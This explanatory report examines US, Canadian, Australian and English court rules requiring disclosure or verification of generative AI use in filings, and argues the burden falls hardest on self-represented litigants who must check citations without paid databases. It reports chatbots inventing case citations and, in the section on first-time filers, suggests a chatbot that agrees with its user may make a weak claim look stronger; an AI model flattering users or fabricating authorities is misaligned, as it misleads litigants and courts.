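# Who bears the cost of mandatory AI use disclosure rules

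## What do AI disclosure rules require, and of whom?

AI disclosure rules are court instructions about the use of generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request. They require anyone who files a document to state whether such software helped produce it, to certify that a person checked what it wrote, or often both. Federal judges in the United States began issuing these rules in 2023, and state courts and courts in Canada and Australia now have their own versions. Most of the American rules apply to both lawyers and self-represented (or "pro se") litigants, who take part in a case without a lawyer.

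*Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), a written order published on FindLaw, requires everyone who files in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas to attach a "Certificate of Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage" to any document prepared with the help of AI. The filer must disclose the use, identify each tool, explain how it helped, and state that he has confirmed the accuracy of every part the tool contributed to, including each factual assertion and citation. Magistrate Judge Bill Davis issued the order after a hearing on April 16, 2026, about the exchange of evidence before trial. At the hearing, Essandoh, who was suing the bank, admitted that inaccuracies in his part of a joint report came from relying on generative AI. The order names no lawyer for him. The court will assume that a filing without a certificate was prepared without AI, so a filer who used AI and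 omits the certificate could be making a false statement.

The certificate requirement grew out of *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which two personal injury lawyers filed a brief written by ChatGPT that cited cases that did not exist. The judge sanctioned them in June 2023. Law360 Pulse's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes the incident as a catalyst for the orders that several judges then issued. The judge in *Mata* also listed the harms of fabricated citations, and other judges, including Davis, still copy the list: the opposing party spends time and money exposing the fabrication, the court loses time, the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and the public grows more cynical about the legal system. Most of these harms arise no matter who wrote the brief, which helps explain why a remedy for careless lawyers came to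 cover people without lawyers.

### What the filer must write

Judges usually make these rules by standing order, an instruction that applies to every case before one judge or court, though some districts have put them in their local rules. The mildest rules require filers to disclose only that they used AI. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from an advisory body in England and Wales, reproduces one such local rule from the Northern District of Texas. A brief written with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page" under a set heading, and the filer must identify the specific passages only if the judge orders it.

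Other judges require the details upfront. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, whose 2025 order the Civil Justice Council also reprints, requires attorneys and pro se parties to name the tool, explain how they used it, and "identify precisely what portion or portions of the document contain the generated content". They must also certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record. Identifying the generated portions is easy for someone who pasted in two paragraphs, but much harder for someone who went back and forth with a chatbot for an evening and rewrote the result, because the generated text is then mixed with their own.

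Davis's certificate resembles the one required by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, which dates from April 2025 and governs filings in Tyler, another division of the same district. The Tyler order requires each filing to come with a certificate disclosing whether the party used generative AI, which tool, and how, and certifying that the party checked the accuracy of whatever the tool drafted or assisted. But under the same order, a filing without a certificate is presumed to have involved no AI, so a person who used none can reasonably wonder whether to attach one. Davis's version, a year later, removes the doubt by requiring the certificate only from people who used AI.

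Judge Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida requires all parties before her, "through counsel or pro se", to end every filing with one of two certifications (*In re Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026). The filer must certify either that they used no generative AI in drafting and preparing the filing, or that a human being personally reviewed any language drafted by AI, "even if later edited by a human", for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities and reflect them accurately. The certification takes a sentence or two, need not name the tool, and does not count against the page limit.

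Judge Moe, who sits in the same district, wrote a far more demanding pair of certificates in May 2026. Despite its title, *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) covers the filings in a single case. Each filer must copy one of two certificates word for word, under penalty of perjury. Even the one for people who used no AI runs to about 250 words. In it, the signer swears to have reviewed both the order and the federal rule on signing court papers, accepts a duty to read every cited case, and acknowledges that a false statement could lead to criminal prosecution. Even a person without a lawyer must copy a sentence saying that counsel could lose the right to practice in the district. The certificate for people who did use AI has a blank for describing how they used it, followed by an oath that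 the signer personally read every case. Moe also applied the requirement to documents already on file, giving the parties ten days to certify or withdraw them.

Some courts require filers to verify AI output but not to disclose that they used AI. In June 2026 Connecticut's state judges ordered attorneys and pro se filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, with case-ending sanctions for those who do not, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to require human review of all filings that use AI, as Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo in Texas only reminds "all counsel and pro se parties" that whoever signs a paper is responsible for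 its content, even if generative AI drafted it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

Outright bans are the rarest kind of rule. Judge Christopher Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio, in *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, forbids any attorney "or a pro se party" to use AI in preparing any filing. He also requires everyone in a case to tell the court immediately if they discover that AI was used in any document filed in it, so each side must report the other's AI use as well as its own. Crowell & Moring place the federal bans among the earlier orders and found the 2025 orders closer to disclosure requirements and reminders.

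### What a certificate adds to the duty that already exists

Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, already requires filers to make certifications about the accuracy of their papers. It applies when "an attorney or unrepresented party" presents a paper to the court, whether by signing it, filing it or later arguing from it. That person certifies that the paper serves no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing the law, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. A fourth clause covers denials of the other side's facts. A self-represented litigant who cites an invented case can therefore break Rule 11 even in a court with no AI order.

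A brief with real citations and honest facts satisfies Rule 11 however it was written. A disclosure rule also requires the filer to disclose AI use, and a judge such as Berger or Moe may strike an accurate brief that lacks the required certificate.

The standard can also change. Rule 11 holds people to what they believe "to the best of the person's knowledge" after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and those last words let a judge consider that the signer has no legal training or law library. Moe's certificates don't allow for this on the point that matters most to her, which is whether someone who used AI read every case.

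Lawyers have argued that certificates are redundant. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that attorneys certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had reviewed the output. Many attorneys replied that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the plan in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Their objection is a good one for people who learned Rule 11 in law school, but weaker for someone who has never heard of the rule and does not know that chatbots invent cases. Moe's stated purpose is to secure every filer's "inescapable recognition" of the Rule 11 duty. On that reasoning the certificate is mainly a warning, and the people who most need it are the least used to reading such a text.

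A court that only wants assurance that citations are accurate can require an accuracy representation without mentioning AI. This is a signed promise that the cited authorities exist and that the filer has cited them correctly, whatever tool the filer used.

### What counts as AI

Anyone who must swear that no AI was used in a document needs to know what counts as AI, and the orders define it very differently. Berger uses the phrase "generative AI" without defining it. The Tyler order defines it as a computer tool "capable of generating new content" in response to a prompt by learning from a large database of examples, and includes any substantially similar tool. The *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* from the 19th Circuit Court of Illinois, a state trial court, is much broader. It covers "any technology that simulates human intelligence", including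 systems that generate recommendations or predictions. Read literally, that includes the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. This breadth does limited harm in Illinois because the order mostly prohibits particular misuses, such as filing citations that nobody verified. But if the same definition applied to Moe's oath that AI was not used "in any way", almost any typed document would carry a risk of perjury.

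Moe and Boyko both try to limit the problem by exempting the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and internet search engines such as Google and Bing. But the UNC Law Library points out that Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order search results for decades, and that many judges write "AI" when they mean generative AI, so a lawyer may use AI without knowing it or without knowing whether to disclose it. Google also now prints an AI-written summary above many of its results, so a litigant who copies a case name from one has used both a search engine and generative AI. Moe exempts only the "traditional" use of these services, without defining the word. She tells people who are unsure to resolve every doubt in favor of disclosure and to explain the uncertainty in the blank. That advice is clear, but it will lead cautious people to declare AI use when they have little reason to think they used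 it.

Exempting the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw may also disadvantage litigants who cannot get access to them, according to Elizabeth Guo, a Harvard law student who maintains the *AI Court Rules Tracker*, an index of American court rules on generative AI. Boyko's ban, for example, exempts "information gathered from legal search engines", and Lexis and Westlaw now sell generative assistants inside their databases. A subscriber could argue that this wording permits the assistant's answers, but someone with only a free chatbot could not make that argument. It is unknown whether Boyko would accept it.

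The Canadian Federal Court offers the most usable test. Its notice to lawyers and parties, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), covers AI whose role "resembles that of a co-author" and excludes voice recognition, document editing and tools that only suggest changes for a person to make by hand. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that Justice Alan Diner put this to filers as a question: is AI doing something that I would previously have done myself? On that test, filers need not declare a grammar checker, but they must declare an AI translation or a request to AI for the leading cases, even if they then check that each case exists.

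### How many orders there are

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* is one of the larger tallies, and it is easy to misread. In late October 2026 it listed 194 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", up from 145 in the middle of the year, and 5 under "Prohibits Use of AI", which was unchanged. Another 492 entries only suggest caution. The tracker labels 884 entries as concerning generative AI and only 66 as concerning any AI use, so definitions as wide as the Illinois one seem to be uncommon.

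The tracker's entries include more than standing orders. When the firm relaunched it in May 2026, it described the contents, then over 550 items, as standing orders, local rules and decisions, and said it was adding 10 to 15 new decisions a week on the misuse of generative AI (Ropes & Gray, 2026). An entry can therefore be a ruling that penalizes one litigant or a local rule that binds everyone in a district. The label behind the figure of 194 also combines disclosure with verification, which are different burdens. The figure is good evidence that such requirements are spreading and that bans are not, but it doesn't show how many courts require people without lawyers to declare AI use, or how many people those courts affect.

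For a litigant, the number of orders matters less than how much they differ. A federal magistrate judge writing for Thomson Reuters notes that some orders require disclosure, some require certification, and some ban AI altogether, and that definitions "vary or are missing altogether". The judge adds that lawyers can comply, but that it takes time and careful reading. In the Middle District of Florida, a person's obligation in the spring of 2026 could be Berger's short certificate or Moe's sworn page, depending on the judge and the case.

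### Canada, Australia, and England and Wales

Canada's Federal Court applies the same disclosure rule to lawyers and self-represented litigants. Its notice requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content, and gives sample wording: AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". The court promises that a declaration will not by itself count against the filer, though Schmitz reported in 2024 that hardly anyone was making one. Lawyers owe duties to the court that self-represented people do not, but the court thought it unfair to impose special AI duties only on the self-represented while counsel relied on their existing ones, so it bound both. The rule remains in place, and the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still refer self-represented litigants to it.

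The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, issued by Chief Justice Mortimer (2026), requires disclosure when AI has summarized or analyzed the material a witness relies on, created images or recordings for the court, or otherwise affected how the court may use the evidence. For other documents, a party must disclose AI use only if the court requires it. But the note applies to litigants "whether they have legal representation or not", and everyone must be ready to explain which tool they used, how, and for what purpose, which amounts to a duty to keep records. Among state courts, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model*, a comparison by Williams, Roe and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Clayton Utz, ranks New South Wales as the most prescriptive because affidavits and witness statements there must state that generative AI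 did not produce their content. Victoria requires no statement up front but has the widest definition of AI.

England and Wales has so far required no general declaration of AI use, and current proposals concern evidence. The Civil Justice Council's final report of October 2026 recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, with a similar duty for experts, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the working group rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments or identify their tools. People without lawyers, known as litigants in person, were outside the group's remit, but it recommended that the Council and the civil rule committee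 consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". Judges already treat them differently from lawyers, whose professional duties take the place of questions about AI use. Judicial guidance from October 2025, quoted in the Council's interim report, says there is "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to its use" if the use is responsible, though this depends on context. If a litigant in person appears to have used a chatbot, the same guidance tells judges that it is appropriate to ask about it and about what checks the person made.

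## Who goes to court without a lawyer, and which of them use AI?

Most Americans who go through a civil case without a lawyer do so in a state court, usually because someone has sued them. The best-known count comes from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2015), which examined 925,344 civil cases, excluding family disputes, that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. In 76% of them at least one party, usually the defendant, had no lawyer. Nearly two-thirds of the cases were contract disputes, chiefly debt collection and landlord-tenant cases. Three-quarters of the judgments were for less than $5,200, so a lawyer could easily have cost a defendant more than losing. Small claims courts were created for people to use without a lawyer, but 76% of plaintiffs in the sample's small claims cases had one.

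Colorado has much newer figures. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers three kinds of case filed between July 2025 and June 2026, and gives separate figures for the side that brought the case and the side that had to respond.

| Type of case in Colorado | Filing parties without a lawyer | Responding parties without a lawyer |
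|---|---|---|
| County civil (mostly debt collection, also evictions) | 17% | 96% |
| District civil (without tax liens and foreclosures) | 16% | 61% |
| Family | 76% | 74% |

The 96% figure includes defendants who never responded to the lawsuit, so it is not the share who wrote their own court papers. Colorado counts a party as having no lawyer if none had appeared for them by the day in July 2026 when the court extracted the data. Judgments ended 46% of the cases in NCSC's older sample, and NCSC thought most of those were default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant does not answer. A defendant who files nothing never has to sign an AI certificate. A certificate could conceivably discourage a few more people from answering, but nobody appears to have tested that.

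A disclosure rule in a state court would therefore most affect the people who do file, and many of them are in family cases. Colorado counted 66,625 filing parties without a lawyer, just over half of them in family cases. In 68% of family cases, neither side had a lawyer.

State courts are also getting more debt cases. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* uses preliminary reports from about 20 states and territories, where contract filings rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and the category that typically holds suits by debt collectors and other creditors grew from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000. Companies that sue over debts usually have lawyers, who can paste the same certificate into every complaint, while each defendant who answers has to work out the disclosure rule for a single case.

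### Income, schooling and language

Representation counts like Colorado's don't record litigants' income, education or language. The closest evidence comes from court help centers, which give people without lawyers free legal information and brief advice. Maryland's centers collect this information from some visitors. In fiscal 2024, according to the Maryland Judiciary, most of them reported a household income below $50,000, in a state where the median is about $100,000. The report's text puts the share at 75%, but the figures in its chart add up to 68%. About 48% had no education beyond high school, if the chart's lowest category, which appears to be mislabeled, means people who did not finish high school. Another 24% had a bachelor's or advanced degree. English was the main language at home for 87% and Spanish for 10%. A year later, the largest group still had a high school education and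 an income under $50,000, according to the Maryland Judiciary's *Resources for Self-Represented Litigants in the Maryland Courts*.

The figures cover only people who found a help center, and some centers collect the information only at certain times of year. Someone who reads too little English to find a center, or who assumes that nobody there speaks their language, would not be counted. So 87% probably overstates the share of people going to court alone in Maryland who speak English at home, though the data don't show by how much.

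Home language and schooling are also rough measures of whether someone can read a page of legal English and understand what signing it commits them to. A person who speaks Spanish at home may read English well, and a high school graduate who has only ever spoken English may struggle with an oath as long as Judge Moe's. National surveys test adults' reading and ask people how well they speak English, but they don't identify people with court cases, so they can't show whether people without lawyers read worse than everyone else.

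### The rise in federal court

Federal courts handle less than a tenth of the country's civil litigation, but federal judges wrote most of the American AI rules described so far, and the best measurements of AI use in court documents come from federal cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzes more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of these cases for almost two decades, then 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The 2025 share amounted to 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022. When prisoners' cases and appeals are included, people without lawyers bring about a third of new federal civil suits and appeals, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

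Almost all of the growth in federal cases involving people without lawyers is among plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The typical newcomer to federal court without a lawyer therefore chose to sue, while the typical person without a lawyer in a state debt case was sued by a creditor.

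Shah and Levy found that the share of people without lawyers rose sharply in the types of case where self-representation was already common before 2022, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely moved in the others, which include patent and product liability cases. According to New England Biz Law Update (2026), the legal analytics company Lex Machina similarly found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed more than 16% of employment suits in 2025, up from under 10% in 2021.

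People who represent themselves now also have busier cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the average federal court recorded 158% more docket entries, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing dates, in the first 180 days of their cases than it did before capable chatbots arrived. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the increase came from a larger number of cases. Litigants who file more papers have to certify more often in a court like Judge Berger's, where every filing must end with a certification.

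### How many use AI

Shah and Levy also checked for AI-written text in the complaints that open federal cases. They drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The 2026 figure is 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone could move it by about five percentage points either way.

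The 18% figure covers complaints by lawyers as well as complaints by people representing themselves. The sample tilted toward lawyers because it came from a public archive that relies on uploads from users of a browser extension, many of them attorneys, journalists and researchers. Shah and Levy reason that if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, 18% is an underestimate of AI use in federal complaints. That is plausible, but their sample can't show whether people without lawyers do use AI more.

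*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only plaintiffs without lawyers. Its text analysis uses 12,842 complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025, all in civil rights or a catch-all category of suits under other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson did the scoring without a commercial detector, using three traits that earlier research had linked to AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if its average rank on the three passed the 75th percentile. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also passed that threshold, so the useful number is the increase in the flagged share from before ChatGPT. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form.

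The baseline also means that some of the flagged complaints are ordinary human writing, which blurs any comparison between flagged and unflagged filers. False flags are a particular problem for people writing in a second language, whose own prose may resemble a chatbot's. Cohen-Sasson notes that the method is also unlikely to catch someone who used AI for translation, legal research, brainstorming or light editing. Many disclosure rules would cover several of those uses, so people with something to declare probably outnumber those whose complaints look AI-written.

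JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports the one direct survey outside the courts, which the legal charity carried out with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 3,287 people surveyed across the UK, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had discussed it with a chatbot. Many of those disputes will never have reached a court, so the survey is better evidence of how readily people turn to a chatbot for legal help than of how many litigants use one.

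### First-time filers

Experience is the clearest difference between the two groups in Cohen-Sasson's study. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT came out, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the rest. "First-time" means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so the person could have sued before in another court or in another type of case. Still, the result suggests that AI complaints don't come mainly from a few people who sue constantly. First-time filers have to find the disclosure rule, often in a separate order, before they can follow it, while repeat filers who have seen a certificate before can copy it into the next case.

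Flagged complaints also contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4. Someone who must certify that every citation is real and accurately described therefore has more to check, and checking case law is the part of the job newcomers are least equipped to do.

Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and their win rates did not differ significantly. These figures cover only finished cases, and many recent cases had not finished. Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations that the data cannot distinguish: a chatbot may add legal polish without the specific facts that a federal complaint needs, easier drafting may lead people to file weaker claims, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make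 a weak claim look stronger. Shah and Levy found little change over time across all cases without lawyers. Among those that ended early, judges dismissed about 60% before the AI period and 63% since. The two results are compatible because most complaints filed without a lawyer still show no sign of AI.

The share of freely written complaints flagged for AI also varied by region. It was 33.3% in the states of the Tenth Circuit, the highest of any circuit, and 14.9% in the Ninth. The Tenth Circuit's appeals court now requires human review of filings that use AI, but that rule covers appeals, and these complaints were filed in the trial courts below it.

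### What fee waivers show about poverty

Federal courts do not ask plaintiffs their income, so Cohen-Sasson used fee waivers as a rough measure of poverty. Plaintiffs can apply for a waiver by declaring under penalty of perjury that they cannot afford the $405 filing fee. Waivers appeared in 27.3% of the AI-flagged cases and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Among all federal plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterward.

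The number of filings with a fee waiver rose even though their share fell. Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 4,152 filings a quarter by plaintiffs without lawyers before the release and 6,423 after it. Applying the waiver rates to those averages gives roughly 1,760 filings a quarter with a waiver before and 2,310 after, an increase of about 30%. Filings without a waiver rose about 70%, from about 2,400 to about 4,120. So more poor people are suing without lawyers than before, but about three-quarters of the added filings came from people who paid the fee.

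In a simple economic model in Shah and Levy's paper, a person with a claim hires a lawyer if the price, *p*, is no higher than the value they place on the better result and the effort saved. Chatbots make it easier to draft papers alone, which lowers the value of a lawyer by some amount, *a*. The people who switch to representing themselves are those who previously valued a lawyer at between *p* and *p + a*. They would have hired a lawyer before, so they are unlikely to be the poorest litigants. The model also allows for new entrants, who would not have sued without AI and could have any income. The number of filings by people with lawyers stayed about level, which suggests new entrants rather than switchers, unless new clients replaced the people who switched. In either case, a person may be able to afford the $405 filing fee but not a lawyer.

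Self-representation is therefore an unreliable sign of poverty, and an even worse guide to who will struggle with an AI disclosure certificate. A fee waiver is also a bad guide, because the application covers money, not reading or English. A graduate student with no income may qualify for a waiver and find the certificate easy, while a restaurant owner who pays the fee and writes English as a third language may need an afternoon and a relative's help to understand it. If a court tried to help people who read poorly by exempting everyone with a fee waiver, it would miss many of them.

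### Whether AI explains the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* questions whether AI caused the growth, arguing that Shah and Levy claimed more than their data could support and overlooked other causes. The number of people suing without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as household debt climbed. In 2025 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, and by October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. People those agencies might once have protected had to sue for themselves.

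Cohen-Sasson's data give some support to Georgetown Law's argument about timing. In the last four quarters before ChatGPT, people without lawyers already brought 13.1% of federal civil cases, above the average of 11.3% since fiscal 2008. The argument about federal enforcement also fits the data, since the types of case that grew most were civil rights and consumer credit, where agencies used to act on people's behalf. Shah and Levy say that they cannot identify a causal effect, but that the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

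The economic part of the argument is weaker. According to the reply, people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. That describes state courts well, but in federal court the number of defendants without lawyers fell. If hardship were the main cause, the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers should also have risen, but it fell. The reply's case against the AI figures also mistakenly treats all 1,600 sampled complaints as the work of people without lawyers. Its doubts about AI detectors, particularly for legal writing, still hold.

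Who the rules burden depends partly on which explanation is right. If most of the new plaintiffs came to court because of AI, many of them will have AI use to disclose. If they came because of debt and the retreat of federal agencies, more of them will have used no AI, and a rule like Berger's, which requires a certification from everyone, would burden them without giving the court much useful information.

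### Why federal figures may not describe state courts

Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, where filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler, but they have only begun to collect state data. People without lawyers in state and federal court also differ in more than who sued whom. Women made up 61% of visitors to Maryland's help centers. In Cohen-Sasson's federal sample, software that guesses gender from names classed about 15% to 20% of plaintiffs as women, or 22% to 27% with a looser threshold. Guessing gender from names is crude, and the two groups were not chosen in the same way, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the typical federal plaintiff is quite different from the typical help center visitor.

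Federal plaintiffs and state defendants also often write different kinds of documents. A plaintiff drafting a civil rights complaint from a blank page has an obvious use for a chatbot. Someone answering a debt suit may only need a court form, and the signs of AI were weaker in the federal complaints that people wrote on forms. State defendants could still use AI just as much. They may ask a chatbot what a question on the form means, then type a two-line answer in their own words. No detector would catch that, but a certificate like Judge Moe's, with its oath that the signer did not use AI "in any way", would still require them to disclose it.

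## How can a one-page certificate be a burden?

Signing an AI certificate takes a minute or two. Most of the burden comes earlier, when the filer has to find the rule, work out whether it applies and check the document, and some comes later, as worry about having sworn to something untrue. Researchers in public administration use the term administrative burden for what it costs a person to deal with an official requirement. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divided these costs into learning, compliance and psychological costs. In Herd and Moynihan's later book of the same name, learning costs come from searching for information about a public service, compliance costs from meeting its rules, and psychological costs from the stress, loss of autonomy or stigma of the encounter. Herd and Moynihan apply the idea wherever the state regulates private behavior or structures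 how people seek public services, which includes filing papers in court.

A form's length is a poor guide to its burden. In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) distinguish what the state does from what people experience. A form becomes a burden only when someone has to fill it out, and one person may find it easy while another finds it stressful or insulting. Judge Berger's certification takes a lawyer seconds because the lawyer already knows how to check a citation. Someone who doesn't know how has to learn before they can safely sign the same sentence.

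No published study seems to have measured this burden for an AI disclosure rule, either by timing people as they complete a certificate or by counting those who gave up because of one. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a New York court employee's analysis of that state's AI rules for courts, found no research even on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. The argument that certificates burden these litigants more is therefore an inference from how people check citations and from studies of public benefits, where researchers have measured what happens when applying gets harder.

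### Finding the rule

A filer must first find out whether a rule applies to her. In New York, a statewide court policy that took effect in June 2026 offers a model rule on AI that each judge may adopt or ignore, so the filer has to learn who her judge is and whether that judge has adopted it. If so, she must understand her tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully, and make sure that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes. Williams argues that even lawyers can't properly meet the requirement to understand the tool, because nobody has published reliable error rates for particular tools on particular legal tasks. Self-represented litigants usually also lack the training and colleagues that lawyers can draw on.

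Orders that differ from judge to judge add to what filers must learn. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reports that by early 2024 about 2% of federal trial judges had issued a total of 23 orders. These ranged from a single line to several pages, and some districts already had two or three different ones. Judge Leslie Kobayashi in Hawaii required any party, with or without a lawyer, to name the AI tool and certify the accuracy of what it drafted. Two judges in California advised lawyers to keep every prompt they had used, which is impossible for anyone who learns of the advice after deleting the chat.

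Paul Grimm, a retired judge who directed a judicial institute at Duke Law School, told Law360 that lawyers who practice in several courts are more likely to make mistakes when every judge has a different order. That is a real burden, but lawyers can spread it over many cases. In the 1970s, the legal scholar Marc Galanter described this kind of advantage by distinguishing "repeat players", who go to court often and carry what they learn from one case to the next, from "one-shotters", who rarely go. Companies that sue over consumer debts are repeat players, while most of the people they sue are one-shotters.

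Differences between judges matter even to a one-shotter, who usually faces only one judge, because they make other people's experience less useful to her. A certificate that worked for her cousin, or that she found in an online forum, may be the wrong one for her judge. A court help center can explain one statewide certificate to everybody, but it can't easily keep up with a different one for each courtroom. Grimm and Maura Grossman, a law professor in Toronto, preferred a single rule for each district, adopted through the ordinary rulemaking process.

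Opposing lawyers can also ask a judge to impose a disclosure rule in a case that had none. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny*, written for company lawyers, recommends requesting a case-specific order on generative AI as soon as a self-represented opponent files suit. It suggests modeling the order on the administrative orders of two Florida state circuits, which require self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify that they independently verified their citations and factual claims. A company has good reason to want this, since it pays its lawyers to look for citations that don't exist. But the self-represented opponent will have to learn the order's requirements during the case, while the company's lawyers will already know them.

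### Checking ten citations without a paid database

Suppose a woman suing her former employer uses a free chatbot to draft her complaint, which cites ten cases. That number would be normal for an AI-flagged complaint of about 1,700 words in Cohen-Sasson's federal sample.

At least one of the ten citations could easily be false. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users, and checked the more than 8,000 case citations that resulted. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were false, meaning that the case did not exist or that the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate was 1.23% for the best version, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being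 false, the chance of at least one false citation among ten would be about 49% (1 − 0.9343¹⁰). At the 2024 version's rate, it would be about 12%. False citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

The woman has to learn to read a citation before she can look it up. The citation "995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" refers to a case that begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The relevant passage is on pages 352 and 353, and the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont decided the case in 1993. She can then enter the volume and page into CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Liu and colleagues use this citation as an example of a false one, because a chatbot attached it to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* when it belongs to *Malcolm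 v. National Gypsum Co.* The search will return a real case, so she will miss the error unless she also compares the names.

Sometimes a search for a cited case finds nothing, and the person checking can't tell whether the case is fake or the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on a set that included 132 genuine citations CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. A worried person could easily make the same mistake and delete a genuine citation. References such as "2019 WL 1396975", which use numbers from the paid service Westlaw, are especially likely to be missing from free databases.

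She might next try Google Scholar, but Google does not guarantee that its collection is complete, and it shows some cases only as citations, without the text, according to Internet For Lawyers' *Free California Internet Legal Research*. After that she may need a law library. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* lists options: state residents can use the legal database Fastcase through a free library account, anyone can use Westlaw and Lexis in person, and she may be able to get the answer from the printed volumes or the court clerk. These options are free but take time, which may be what she has least of if she works an hourly job and has no car. A commercial search can cost as much as $100 per query, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite.

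Once she has found a case, she has to read it, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for. A participant in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views on AI, described asking the AI built into Westlaw and Lexis about the insanity defense in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable but cited a case that did not support it. The participant, a lawyer trained to read opinions, caught the problem by reading the case. Other participants thought misleading summaries were harder to detect than invented cases. For a person who has never read a judicial opinion, reading the case is likely to be the longest part of the work and the part she is most likely to get wrong.

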